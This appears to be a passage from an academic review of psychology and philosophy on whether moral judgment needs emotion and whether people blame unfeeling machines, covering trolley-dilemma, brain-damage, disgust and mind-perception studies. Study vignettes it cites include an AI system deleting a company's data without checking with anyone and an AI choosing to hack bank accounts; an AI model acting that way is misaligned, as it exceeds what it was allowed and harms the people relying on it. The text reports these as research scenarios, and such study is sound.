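Intuitions need not be emotions, even if Haidt is right that they come before reasoning. A native English speaker can tell immediately that "the red big bus" is wrong, without knowing the rule or feeling upset. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, argues that many moral intuitions work the same way. People judge a woman who puts poison in a co-worker's coffee much more harshly if she knew what it was than if she mistook it for sugar. They also judge killing more harshly than letting die. May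 infers that people rapidly and unconsciously work out what someone did, what she intended and what happened as a result, and then apply a rule.

Haidt himself says that the contrast between intuition and reasoning is not one between emotion and cognition. His definition of a moral intuition includes an element of liking or disliking, but this can be very slight. A defender of Hume could also answer May that our emotions respond to intentions too, since we are angrier with a poisoner than with someone who picked up the wrong jar. May replies that people make the same distinctions in cases that arouse little emotion in them, such as damage to a hypothetical person's property. May's evidence therefore shows that the speed of a moral judgment doesn't prove it comes from emotion, though it doesn't rule out emotion playing some part in moral intuition.

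### The footbridge in the scanner

In the footbridge dilemma, most people refuse to push the man. But most would pull a switch to send a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it would kill one. Both actions kill one person to save five, and it is hard to say why people judge them differently. Pushing the man uses him to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track is just in the way, but this does not seem to explain the difference. If the side track loops back towards the five, so that they will survive only if the trolley hits the one person and stops, pulling the switch uses that person too, and most people still approve.

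Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) proposed in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* that people judge the two cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional response and the thought of pulling a switch doesn't. They tested this in two experiments, each with nine students who judged 60 dilemmas while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and would do more than redirect an existing threat. Pushing the man off the bridge meets this definition, but pulling the switch does not, because it only redirects the trolley.

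During personal dilemmas, the students had more activity in three brain areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. They also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject one. Greene and his colleagues thought those who approved were slower because they had to overcome an emotional response, much as people take longer to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green.

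The delay was their best evidence that emotion influences the verdict rather than merely accompanying it. But Mackenzie reports that Jonathan McGuire reanalysed the data and traced the result to a few dilemmas that nearly everyone rejected very quickly, such as whether to leave an injured person by the road to protect your car's upholstery. These quick rejections lower the average time for "no", which could produce the difference even if nobody had to overcome an emotion to say "yes". When McGuire left these dilemmas out, the difference was no longer significant. Greene has since conceded that the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas is problematic, but he thinks the brain scans still support his theory.

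The scans alone are weak evidence that moral judgment depends on emotion. They covered 18 people and show that certain brain areas were more active, but they don't show whether an emotion led to the judgment or the judgment led to an emotion. To find out, researchers need to study people whose emotional responses have changed.

### What people with frontal damage can still judge

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps to produce emotions. The damage followed tumour removal in two of them and a burst aneurysm in four. Their intelligence was generally intact, but they sweated less than usual when shown emotionally charged pictures. A clinician, using interviews and relatives' reports, rated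 five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, guilt and embarrassment, and the sixth as having milder problems.

The researchers gave 50 scenarios to these patients, to 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and to 12 people with none:

| Type of scenario | Number | How the six patients answered |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | Much like the others |
| Impersonal, such as pulling the switch | 11 | Much like the others |
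| Personal and easy, such as abandoning your baby because it is a burden | 8 | They rejected every act, as almost everyone did |
| Personal and hard, such as smothering your baby to save a group of people | 13 | They approved more often than either comparison group |

In the hard cases, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. If 25 in 100 healthy people approved of an act, for example, a ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 61 in 100 patients did. With only six patients, the true ratio could be much larger or smaller, but the difference went in the same direction in all 13 hard cases.

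Koenigs and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that the patients relied on rules they still knew. In the footbridge case, pushing the man would save more lives, but most people find the thought of doing it horrible. Someone who feels less horror is more likely to decide by the number of lives saved. Abandoning a baby because it is a burden would save nobody, so the rule against harming people is enough to settle that case, whether or not someone feels horror.

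*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists other studies that found the same tendency in people with frontal injuries or frontotemporal dementia. So emotion probably affects judgments about this kind of dilemma. But the patients still gave ordinary verdicts in most of the moral scenarios despite their severely blunted emotions, which counts against Prinz's claim that moral judgment in general requires emotion. As May points out, utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best results overall, would even say the patients got the hard cases right. Prinz could reply that the patients still had some emotion, or that they had learned their verdicts before their injuries. The first reply would be hard to refute, because nobody has tested a person with no emotions at all.

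The damage also seems to do more than weaken these patients' emotions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Patients with this kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled frustration, which the damage can also cause. *The role of social cognition in decision making* doubts that altered emotion can explain both results in any simple way. It adds that the game involves real money, whereas nobody knows what the patients would do on a real footbridge.

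The damage also affects more than emotion. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of brain damage, these patients tend to judge attempted and accidental harms by their outcomes and overlook what the person intended. The critics' paper *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes an objection to Greene's theory, which is that the patients' damage seems to include a region he thought supported judgments in favour of the greater good. If it does, his theory implies that they should have approved of fewer sacrifices, but they approved of more.

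Damage to the hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved less often than other people of harming one person for the sake of several, and sweated more as they decided. This fits the idea that stronger arousal makes people less willing to accept such harm. But the researchers did not change arousal on its own, so another effect of the damage, such as a change in how the patients pictured the scene, could explain both results.

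People with ventromedial damage are often much better at moral judgment than at acting well in daily life, and many develop the acquired sociopathy that Damm discusses. May describes them as able to think through their options but lacking the gut feelings that normally guide a choice. A patient might agree that he ought to repay his sister and know that she needs the money for rent, but spend it on a boat. These patients make imprudent decisions as well as morally questionable ones. They are not typically manipulative or violent, unlike people with psychopathy as May describes them.

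### Does disgust make people harsher?

Researchers have mostly used disgust to test whether emotion is sufficient for moral judgment. A bad smell can disgust people without giving them any moral opinion, so if it makes them condemn a stranger's tax fraud more severely, the disgust itself must be the cause. Anger is a poor choice because someone who is angry about a stolen wallet already believes that the thief did wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether the anger or the belief produced the verdict.

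Early experiments seemed to show this. In one, psychologists hypnotized people to feel disgust at an ordinary word such as "often", then gave them stories with and without the word. May reports that, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100, the disgusted group rated a story about bribery 91 on average, and the other group rated it 79. Other researchers induced disgust with a foul spray, a filthy desk, a bitter drink or a film scene in which a man reaches into a revolting toilet.

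Landy and Goodwin searched for every experiment of this kind, published or not, and found 51, with 5,102 participants. Fifty of them tested whether disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. On average it did, but by only 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 54 in 100 disgusted people would judge more harshly than the average person in the comparison group.

Even this small effect may not be real. It was 0.17 in published studies but 0.03, and not significant, in unpublished ones. Small studies usually err in both directions, but the small published ones mostly overestimated the effect, as would happen if studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction that estimates how many studies are missing and adds them back. It added ten, and the effect fell to −0.01. The correction relies on guesses about what the missing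 studies found, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but the unpublished studies they obtained also showed an effect close to zero.

Tastes and smells had a somewhat larger effect than pictures or memories, and the bitter drink had the largest effect of any taste or smell. Eleven laboratories later repeated the bitter-drink experiment with a total of 1,137 people, and their combined result was not significantly different from zero. Landy and Goodwin also mention a failed attempt to repeat a study in which washing one's hands after a disgusting film made people more lenient. The repeat study was large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting the original effect.

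The experiments could also exaggerate the effect by provoking reactions other than disgust. A participant at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the researcher for seating her there, and someone who watches a drug addict search a toilet may disapprove of him. Either reaction could make people judge more harshly. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as the likely upper limit of the effect.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge others more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of .23 between the two tendencies in data from 72,443 people. But the correlation doesn't show which comes first. Someone with strict standards may notice unwashed neighbours and dog mess more, and so feel disgusted more often. Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, still considers the relationship unresolved, partly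 because people who say a crime disgusts them may not mean it literally.

To support Prinz's claim that emotion is sufficient for moral judgment, disgust must make people condemn acts they would otherwise have thought innocent, not just rate acts more harshly. Only 13 of the experiments used innocent acts. In those, disgust raised ratings of wrongness by 0.21 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. The effect was again smaller in the unpublished studies, where it was not significant.

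Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, doubts that such ratings are genuine moral judgments. Suppose a hypnotized woman says that a student did wrong by organizing a debate, and then learns that the hypnotist made her feel sick at the word "often". If she understands what "wrong" means, she should take her verdict back. If she still insists that the student did wrong but can offer only her nausea as a reason, we should wonder whether she knows what "wrong" means.

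So there is little evidence that a passing feeling is enough to produce a moral judgment. Landy and Goodwin acknowledge that their results don't rule out an important role for other emotions. A reader's anger at a fraudster might shape her verdict far more than a bad smell in the room would, but her anger is much harder to separate from her beliefs about the fraud. May concludes more generally that there is no compelling evidence that the felt part of an emotion is either necessary or sufficient for moral judgment, though he doesn't claim that anyone has proved the opposite.

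### Learning, noticing, judging and acting

Suppose a nurse in a care home sees an old man wince and realizes that he hasn't been getting his painkillers. She thinks a colleague has neglected him, and she stays after her shift to report it. Emotion could have helped her in four ways, some better supported by evidence than others. It could have helped her learn as a child that ignoring people's pain is wrong, drawn her attention to the man's face, produced her judgment that a colleague had neglected him, or made her stay late.

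Some evidence suggests that people need emotion to learn morality. Adults who suffer ventromedial damage keep their knowledge of moral rules, but *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to this part of the brain before the age of 16 can interfere with moral development and lead to severe antisocial behaviour. We would expect this difference if children need emotion to learn morality and adults can rely on what they have already learned. May thinks it plausible that children need emotion, since they have to learn what matters before they can reason well, and emotions direct their attention to it. But people with early damage are also insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, and attempts to correct their behaviour repeatedly fail, so they might have trouble learning rules of any kind. The evidence also concerns how human children learn, so it can't establish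 Rodogno's claim that nobody could acquire moral concepts without emotion.

It is fairly uncontroversial that emotions help people notice things. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, says they partly control our attention, and May, who is sceptical about most claims for emotion, agrees that they point us towards morally relevant facts. Emotions can also mislead us. Mackenzie cites the finding that something as trivial as coming across a dime can make people more willing to help others. A nurse who felt little on seeing a patient wince could still discover the missed doses by checking the medicine chart.

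The evidence that people need emotion is weakest for making the moral judgment itself, which is where Prinz most needs it. There is reasonable evidence that emotion affects verdicts about killing one person with one's own hands to save others, but little evidence that people need it to judge more ordinary wrongs, such as the neglect of a patient. May suggests that even in the footbridge dilemma, patients with blunted emotions may just pay less attention to the man on the bridge. If so, the dilemmas are further evidence that emotion helps people notice things. Mackenzie also questions how much anyone can learn from quick answers to imaginary cases, since people usually make moral decisions over time and think about their own commitments as they do so. This is a good reason not to generalize from trolley cases, whichever side the results favour.

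The evidence that emotion matters is strongest for acting on moral judgments. Kauppinen cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson in which people who felt concern for someone helped even when they would have lost nothing by not helping. People with acquired sociopathy seem to show the reverse, because they still know the rules but no longer reliably act on them. Most people who lost their emotional responses would probably become much less reliable at doing what they thought was right.

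### What an emotion does and how it feels

When a dog runs at someone, fear speeds up her pulse, fixes her attention on the dog and prepares her to run. The fear also feels like something to her. Psychologists can measure the first three effects, and most of the studies of moral judgment measured effects of this kind. Greene and his colleagues recorded brain activity and how long people took to answer. Koenigs and colleagues recorded sweating and choices, and relied on relatives' reports of the patients' emotions in daily life. Their paper describes the emotional processes behind moral judgment as "conscious or unconscious", so even their conclusion doesn't require that anyone feel anything.

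The disgust experiments come closest to testing the effect of the feeling itself, because most of the researchers checked that participants were disgusted, often by asking them. The disgust made little or no difference to their verdicts. This is some evidence that one feeling, without any relevant thought, has little influence on moral judgment. The experiments did not test feelings about the case being judged, such as the nurse's pity for the old man.

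May's distinction between feelings and thoughts also differs from the distinction between felt and unfelt states. Even if he is wrong and people cannot make moral judgments without the bodily and motivational side of emotion, that side might contribute to those judgments without anyone feeling it.

Kauppinen suggests that a mother's concern for her distressed child is hard to ignore, arguably because it feels like a demand. But a state that took the same priority over her other aims might move her to help just as reliably if she didn't feel it. We can't tell which is true from Batson's experiments, because his participants felt the concern that moved them to help.

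## Must people see feeling in a machine before they treat it as a moral agent?

Even if an unfeeling machine could be a moral agent, people might refuse to treat it as one. Psychologists study this by asking people what a machine can think and feel, and then whether they would blame it for harm or let it make moral decisions.

### Two dimensions of mind

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. In each survey, people compared pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans.

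The capacities fell into two groups. Characters who seemed more capable of hunger also tended to seem more capable of fear, pain and pleasure. Those who seemed to have more self-control also tended to seem better at remembering and planning. The researchers called the first group experience and the second agency. Adults scored high on both, but God seemed to have a lot of agency and little experience.

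Some respondents instead said which of two characters would deserve punishment more if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, their answers correlated at 0.82 with perceived agency but only 0.22 with perceived experience. Answers about which character it would be more painful to harm correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency is linked to being a moral agent and perceived experience to being a moral patient. Gray, Young and Waytz later built on this in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012), with a theory that people understand any wrong as something an intentional agent does to a suffering patient.

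If this is right, people could hold a robot responsible because it seems to plan and control itself, even if it doesn't seem to feel anything. But 13 characters are too few to show that experience is irrelevant, because a correlation of 0.22 in a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.38 to 0.69.

The link with agency also follows partly from what counts as agency. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing" among the agency capacities, and people would unsurprisingly rather punish a character who knows right from wrong. Cognitive empathy, the ability to understand how others feel, also belonged more to agency than to experience.

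### Who may decide?

Bigman and Gray suspected that seeing something as a moral agent also depends partly on thinking it can feel. They cited Himma, as well as Damm's argument about autism and psychopathy, and suggested that ordinary people might share these philosophers' intuition that feeling matters. If so, people would be less likely to see machines as moral agents, because they think machines can calculate but can't feel.

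In the parole study, 240 people read about either a supercomputer or a committee of experts. They rated its mental capacities, then said how far they agreed that it should make parole decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the computer scored 1.80 for permissibility and the committee 3.42. The gap in perceived experience was larger, at 1.20 against 3.70, and the gap in perceived agency was smaller, at 2.73 against 3.88.

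Other participants judged decisions about driving, surgery and missile strikes, and always preferred the human:

| Decision | Machine | Human | Did perceived experience help to explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | Not measured |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | Yes |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 | Yes |
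| Missile strike that either succeeds or fails | 1.90 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Risky surgery that cures a child | 2.71 | 3.43 | Not significantly |

The last column comes from a mediation analysis, which tests whether one difference might explain another. Suppose patients recover faster in a hospital that has more nurses than another. If the difference in recovery shrinks when we compare wards with equal numbers of nurses, the nurses may be part of the reason. Bigman and Gray estimated how much of the gap in permissibility would remain if the human and the machine had received equal ratings for mind. In the study of successful and failed missile strikes, the gap was 1.63 points. Perceived experience accounted for about 0.76 points and perceived agency for about 0.50, which left about 0.38 unexplained.

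These figures are less exact than they look. In that study the computer averaged 1.10 for experience and the colonel 3.30, so the analysis had few cases in which a machine and a human seemed to feel equally. Its estimate of what people would think of a feeling computer relies on how opinions varied among people who nearly all thought the computer felt nothing.

The influence could also run in the other direction, with people rating a mind partly by what they thought of its decision. Participants rated the decision-makers as having more mind when the missile hit its target than when it killed children, although the decision-makers were the same. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer firing missiles might give the computer low ratings on everything.

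In the study of the successful operation, perceived agency was a significant mediator but perceived experience was not. The result for experience is inconclusive, because its estimated contribution was 0.36 of the 0.72-point gap, with plausible values ranging from slightly below zero to more than the whole gap. So the study doesn't show that perceived experience stops mattering when things turn out well.

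### A warmer machine and a better one

A more direct test is to change how much a decision-maker seems to feel. In one experiment, 240 people listened to the medical computer introduce itself, either in a flat voice, saying it had no emotions, or in an expressive voice, saying it did. The expressive introduction raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but the rise in permissibility, from 2.29 to 2.43, was not significant.

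Bigman and Gray suggest that the emotional voice may have made the computer seem better qualified but also eerie, as robots that resemble people too closely often do. A simpler explanation is that most listeners didn't believe the computer could feel. Even with the emotional voice, it scored far lower for experience than the human doctor in the other medical studies, who averaged about 4. So we can't learn from this experiment what people would think of a computer they believed could feel.

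It is easier to persuade people that a human being has little capacity for feeling. In an additional study, participants read about a colonel deciding on a missile strike, who had either a high or a low capacity for experience and either high or low agency. The colonel with a high capacity for experience scored 3.24 for permissibility, and the one with a low capacity scored 2.76. Agency made a similar difference (3.27 against 2.71). This is the researchers' best evidence that perceived feeling matters, because they varied it separately from agency. But even the colonel with a low capacity for experience scored much higher than the computers in the missile studies (1.65 to 1.90). Participants in different studies may not be strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that people also object to machines for reasons other than their perceived lack of feeling.

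People will also overlook a machine's lack of feeling if it is good enough at the job. When the computer and the doctor both made successful decisions 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer to decide about the child's surgery. When the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, about 72% chose the computer. Most of them probably didn't think it could feel.

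This preference disappeared when each participant rated only one decision-maker and so couldn't compare the two. A higher success rate then made no significant difference, and the doctor was still more acceptable than the computer. The researchers also offered 100 people a third option, in which the computer advised the doctor. Sixty-four chose this option, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer alone.

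Participants in all these studies judged whether someone *should* make a decision, which is different from whether that person is a moral agent. Nobody thinks a drunk surgeon should operate, but if he does, we blame him for what happens. And we let a coin decide which football team kicks off without thinking the coin is responsible. So we can't tell whether people think machines are moral agents from their aversion to machines making decisions, or from their choice of the more accurate computer.

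### Holding a machine responsible

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, came closer to measuring moral agency. They recruited 975 people in the United States, each of whom rated 13 of 26 entities on scales from 0 to 100. The entities included 14 AI systems, several animals, a rock and a corporation. To measure perceived moral agency, the researchers asked how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would "deserve to be held morally responsible" for a bad outcome.

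Participants attributed very little experience to the AI systems. The robot vacuum cleaner Roomba averaged 4.9, and the highest scorer, a robot puppy called Jennie, averaged 16.9. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But the systems scored from 23 to 55 for moral agency. A self-driving Tesla scored highest, about level with a chimpanzee.

Among the AI systems, perceived agency and perceived experience predicted moral agency about equally well. Each extra point of perceived agency went with 0.28 more points of moral agency, and each extra point of perceived experience with 0.26. The team's formula for a typical AI system is

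moral agency = 31.5 + 0.28 × perceived agency + 0.26 × perceived experience.

Suppose two participants both give a chatbot 30 for agency, but one gives it 10 for experience and the other gives it 30. The formula predicts that the first will rate its moral agency at about 42.5 and the second at about 47.7, so 20 extra points for experience add only about five points of moral agency. If a third participant also gives it 30 for agency but thinks it feels nothing, and so gives it 0 for experience, the formula still predicts a moral agency rating of 39.9.

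People who see more feeling in an AI system also tend to see it as more of a moral agent, but they don't seem to require any feeling. Differences in perceived mind explained only 11% of the variation in ratings of moral agency. Another factor may be how much damage a system could do. Cicero, a program that plays a board game, got the highest score for agency of any AI system but a low score for moral agency. It could do much less damage than a self-driving car, which can kill someone.

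The 0.26 estimate for the link with experience is also uncertain. When Ladak and colleagues analysed all 26 entities together, the estimate fell to about 0.10 for the AI systems and to roughly zero for everything else. People and animals differ greatly in how much they seem to feel, but once perceived agency was taken into account, this did not affect how responsible participants thought they were.

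The corporation is a clearer example. Participants gave it very high moral agency and little experience. Ladak and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a human, a corporation or a robot decided to use a fertilizer that polluted the groundwater. People blamed the robot somewhat, but less than the human or the corporation. If they had blamed the robot less only because it couldn't feel, they should have blamed the corporation less too. But they may have been thinking of the people who work there, and philosophers who defend the consciousness requirement can explain corporate responsibility in the same way.

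### Does this refute the claim that people require feeling?

One of the team's two questions about moral agency was about deserving responsibility. A participant who rated a car high on this and zero on experience would disagree with Himma about blame, but an average can't show that anyone did so. A car could average 55 because half the participants held it fully responsible and the rest hardly at all, and the first half might be the ones who thought it could feel. The average also combines the two questions, and someone who said it would be very wrong for a car to hit a pedestrian might mean only that the event would be terrible.

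The question was about *moral* responsibility, but some participants may have been thinking only of causal responsibility, which *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) distinguishes from blame. Others may have been thinking of the car's manufacturer, but Ladak and colleagues checked this in a further analysis and thought it unlikely to explain their results.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about individuals in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a system deleting a company's data. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that ran the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting data "without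 checking with anyone first".

Afterwards the jurors rated how far the AI systems they used in daily life could feel pain and pleasure, and 66% gave them zero for both. The correlation between these experience ratings and fault was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. It would have been very high if people had to see feeling in an AI system before they could blame it, because almost all the jurors who blamed one would then have been among the other 34%. Many jurors must therefore have blamed an AI system although they thought such systems felt nothing. Perceived agency had a similar correlation with fault, 0.12.

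The jurors were judging legal fault, and had learned to ask whether each party was careless, caused the harm and could have foreseen it. None of these questions is about feeling, so the training may have led some jurors to blame systems they wouldn't otherwise have held morally responsible. The jurors also rated the AI systems they normally used, which may have seemed different from those in the stories.

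But the jurors don't seem to have been blaming the AI system as a stand-in for the company behind it. In a second round, the researchers told them that the law doesn't allow an AI system to be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Jurors who had been blaming the company should have moved the system's whole share to the company. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI system, some of that share went to the victim or the user. Many jurors may have scaled up all the remaining shares in proportion, but in 27% of the cases the victim or the user got more than a proportional increase would have given them.

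### Robots that are said to be conscious

The best evidence that people do require feeling comes from experiments about imaginary robots. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, gives evidence that consciousness is central to how ordinary people think about responsibility. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2019), in *When Do Robots Have Free Will*, describe one of the experiments, in which participants read about robots that look, talk and act just like humans. A robot called Sal finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Some participants read that the robots feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, and others read that they do none of these things. Participants who read about conscious robots tended to hold Sal responsible and to praise or blame him, while the others tended not to.

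Sal's behaviour was the same in both versions, so participants seem to have made the judgment that Himma would make about a philosophical zombie. However, the descriptions differ in more than feeling. A robot that does "not consciously deliberate about what to do" may sound like one that doesn't deliberate at all. Participants might then have excused Sal because they believed he hadn't thought about what he was doing.

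To separate these possibilities, Nahmias and colleagues described robots or aliens that either had or lacked conscious sensations, conscious emotions, and language and intelligence (Nahmias 2019, *When Would a Robot Have Free Will*). The capacity for emotions seemed to matter more for freedom and responsibility than sensations or even the ability to reason. This fits Himma's remarks about pride and shame. It also suggests that people wouldn't accept a robot as a moral agent if it could see colours but didn't mind anything. The researchers present these as initial findings that others still need to confirm.

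One proposed explanation draws on P. F. Strawson, who thought that responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. We may resent Sal only if we think he cares about something and could feel guilty. A robot with no emotions would be a poor target for resentment, however intelligent it was.

A different objection is that people may not use "conscious" the way philosophers do. Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, suggest that in ordinary use the word mainly has to do with being awake, aware and exercising control. If so, a participant who says that only a conscious robot is responsible may mean that the robot has to know what it is doing, which is closer to access consciousness. The surveys by Gray and colleagues also suggest this. People's ratings of how conscious the characters were were linked almost equally to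 experience and agency, even though the survey described consciousness partly as "having experiences".

### Accidents and intentions

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, also varied agency and experience separately. Their 625 British participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four kinds of machine, each described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. They then judged what Alice did in nine situations, such as swerving to avoid a falling tree and seriously injuring a pedestrian.

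People usually judge humans by their intentions and machines more by the harm they cause. The researchers measured this difference with formulas that predict how wrong an act will seem, from 0 to 1. For a completely unintended act that does the greatest possible harm, the formulas give 0.37 if the agent, Alice, is human and 0.58 if she is a machine with low agency. If she is a machine with high agency, they give 0.41, almost the same as for the human. Describing her as able to feel made no reliable difference.

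So if people think a machine can plan and act, they seem to excuse its accidents much as they would a person's. But when the researchers asked about Alice's experience, they asked about fear, awareness and personality. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, guilt, regret and remorse might influence moral judgment more, and those are the feelings Himma and Strawson would want to know about. Also, the experiment measured how wrong Alice's act seemed, and people can think an act is wrong without blaming whoever did it.

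### What people say about chatbots

Asking people for their reasons is another way to find out whether feeling matters to them. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots apologize, participants said whether they thought chatbots were responsible for their actions, and why. The most common reason, at about 39%, was that chatbots are just programmed code and can't act independently. Another 30% or so said chatbots are machines without consciousness that can't truly understand anything or be morally responsible.

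So some people do give roughly Himma's reason, but more doubt that a chatbot acts at all, which is closer to Johnson's objection to computers. The second group also mentioned consciousness and understanding together, so we can't tell whether they would change their minds about a chatbot that understood everything but felt nothing.

People are more willing to blame an AI system when it seems to act independently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human and an AI system made money by hacking bank accounts. When one party only set the goal of making money and the other chose to hack, participants put more blame on the hacker, whether that was the human or the AI. The researchers suggest that this was because the hacker seemed more autonomous.

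How much people blame a self-driving car can change even when their beliefs about whether it feels presumably don't. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reports that people blame a self-driving car more than they would blame a human driver for a comparable crash. But if a car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the driver more. People are also less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does, perhaps because they don't suspect the machine of doing it on purpose.

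Together, the studies count against the claim that people will treat a machine as a moral agent only if they think it can feel. Many people will give an unfeeling machine some of the blame. They may be less willing to hold it fully responsible, as they would an adult human, and Shepherd's experiment suggests that feeling matters more for full responsibility. Gray and Wegner (2009) point out that people often see moral agency as a matter of degree, and hold adults more responsible than children. Similarly, someone might think that a self-driving car deserves a little blame, but would deserve more if it could feel guilty.

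### What can public opinion show?

Public opinion can weaken arguments that rely on what seems obvious, though it can't show whether an unfeeling machine is a moral agent. One of Himma's arguments, for example, relies on the claim that it is irrational to blame something that isn't conscious. If nearly everyone agreed with that claim, we would have some reason to accept it, or at least to expect his opponents to explain why so many people are mistaken. Nahmias and colleagues similarly argue that defenders of a theory of free will should either show that it fits ordinary intuitions or explain why those intuitions are wrong. But more than a third of the jurors blamed an AI system, so Himma can't assume that everyone shares his intuition.

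Himma could reply that people are sometimes irrational when they blame machines. Bonnefon and colleagues agree that anger at a machine may seem bizarre, because "our anger means nothing to machines". A man who shouts at a printer would probably admit, if asked, that it hadn't wronged him. People who blame a car in a questionnaire might also change their minds if they thought about it longer. To test Himma's claim properly, researchers would need to tell participants that the car can't feel anything, give them the arguments on both sides, and then ask whether it still deserves blame.

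People's opinions about machines also depend on what they believe the machines can do, and those beliefs may be false. Suppose a woman blames a chatbot for bad medical advice because she thinks it weighed up her symptoms and decided to take a risk. If it did neither, her opinion shows that she blames anyone who takes such risks, but not that the chatbot is to blame. Most participants in these studies also lived in North America or Britain, so people elsewhere might answer differently.

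Public attitudes matter more directly to a few theories. Coeckelbergh thinks we should judge robots by how they appear to us. If people are willing to blame machines that don't appear to feel, even his approach gives little reason to require the appearance of feeling. Strawson's theory also starts from the attitudes people have. But a survey can show only that people feel resentment, and Strawson's followers also ask whether it is appropriate in a particular case. *Meta-ethics and AI* makes a similar point about the dispute over experience, which it says observation alone can't settle.

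Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that when experts reasonably disagree about how a self-driving car should divide risk between its passengers and pedestrians, it may be right to follow a public consensus, provided it is free of prejudice. This makes sense because people have to share the roads with these cars and live with the decision. But public opinion would be a poor way to find out whether the car itself can act for moral reasons, because that depends on what the car can do.

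## What does the human evidence tell us about artificial intelligence?

In 2010 Coeckelbergh compared robots without emotions to people with psychopathy. He argued that if morality depends on emotion, such "psychopathic" robots could at best follow rules, and would be dangerous because they would lack full moral agency. He was especially worried about military robots. Since he thought people judge one another by appearances anyway, he suggested building robots that appear to have emotions and to be fully moral.

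A sympathetic face would not make a robot safer if nothing restrained it from shooting civilians. To appear fully moral, the robot would also have to refrain from shooting them, and then its conduct would matter more than whether it seemed to have feelings.

### Is an unfeeling machine like a person with psychopathy?

People with psychopathy have feelings and interests of their own. They get bored and angry, and they may want money or admiration. If a man with psychopathy cheats his aunt out of her savings, he may do it partly because he has little sympathy for her, but he also wants the money. A machine that felt nothing, such as a pocket calculator, would have no sympathy either, but it would also have no greed or boredom to make it cheat anyone.

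A machine becomes dangerous when it has harmful goals, whether from its developers or its training, and the means to pursue them. Those goals need not resemble a selfish person's, so comparing machines to selfish people can also make machines seem safer than they are. Fear of prison restrains some people who don't care about their victims, but it would not restrain a machine that feared nothing.

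The comparison also relies on a view of psychopathy that the evidence has put in doubt. We learn little about a robot by calling it "psychopathic", and we repeat a stereotype about people.

A machine might also learn moral distinctions in a way that people don't. Schmidtke and Coelho (2022), in *Scales and Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics*, argue that AI systems need "grounding" for their ethical concepts, roughly a connection between the concepts and the things they are about. They think psychopathy impairs this grounding and autism leaves it intact. But in their logical system, a computer grounds a sentence by linking it to an image-like representation, which it can compare with data from its sensors. It could do this without feeling anything. So even if psychopathy does impair grounding in people, a machine might not need feelings to have it.

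Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in yet another way. Developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of mostly human writing, which includes many arguments about right and wrong, and then train them to behave like a helpful assistant. They are not the rule-following robots that Coeckelbergh had in mind.

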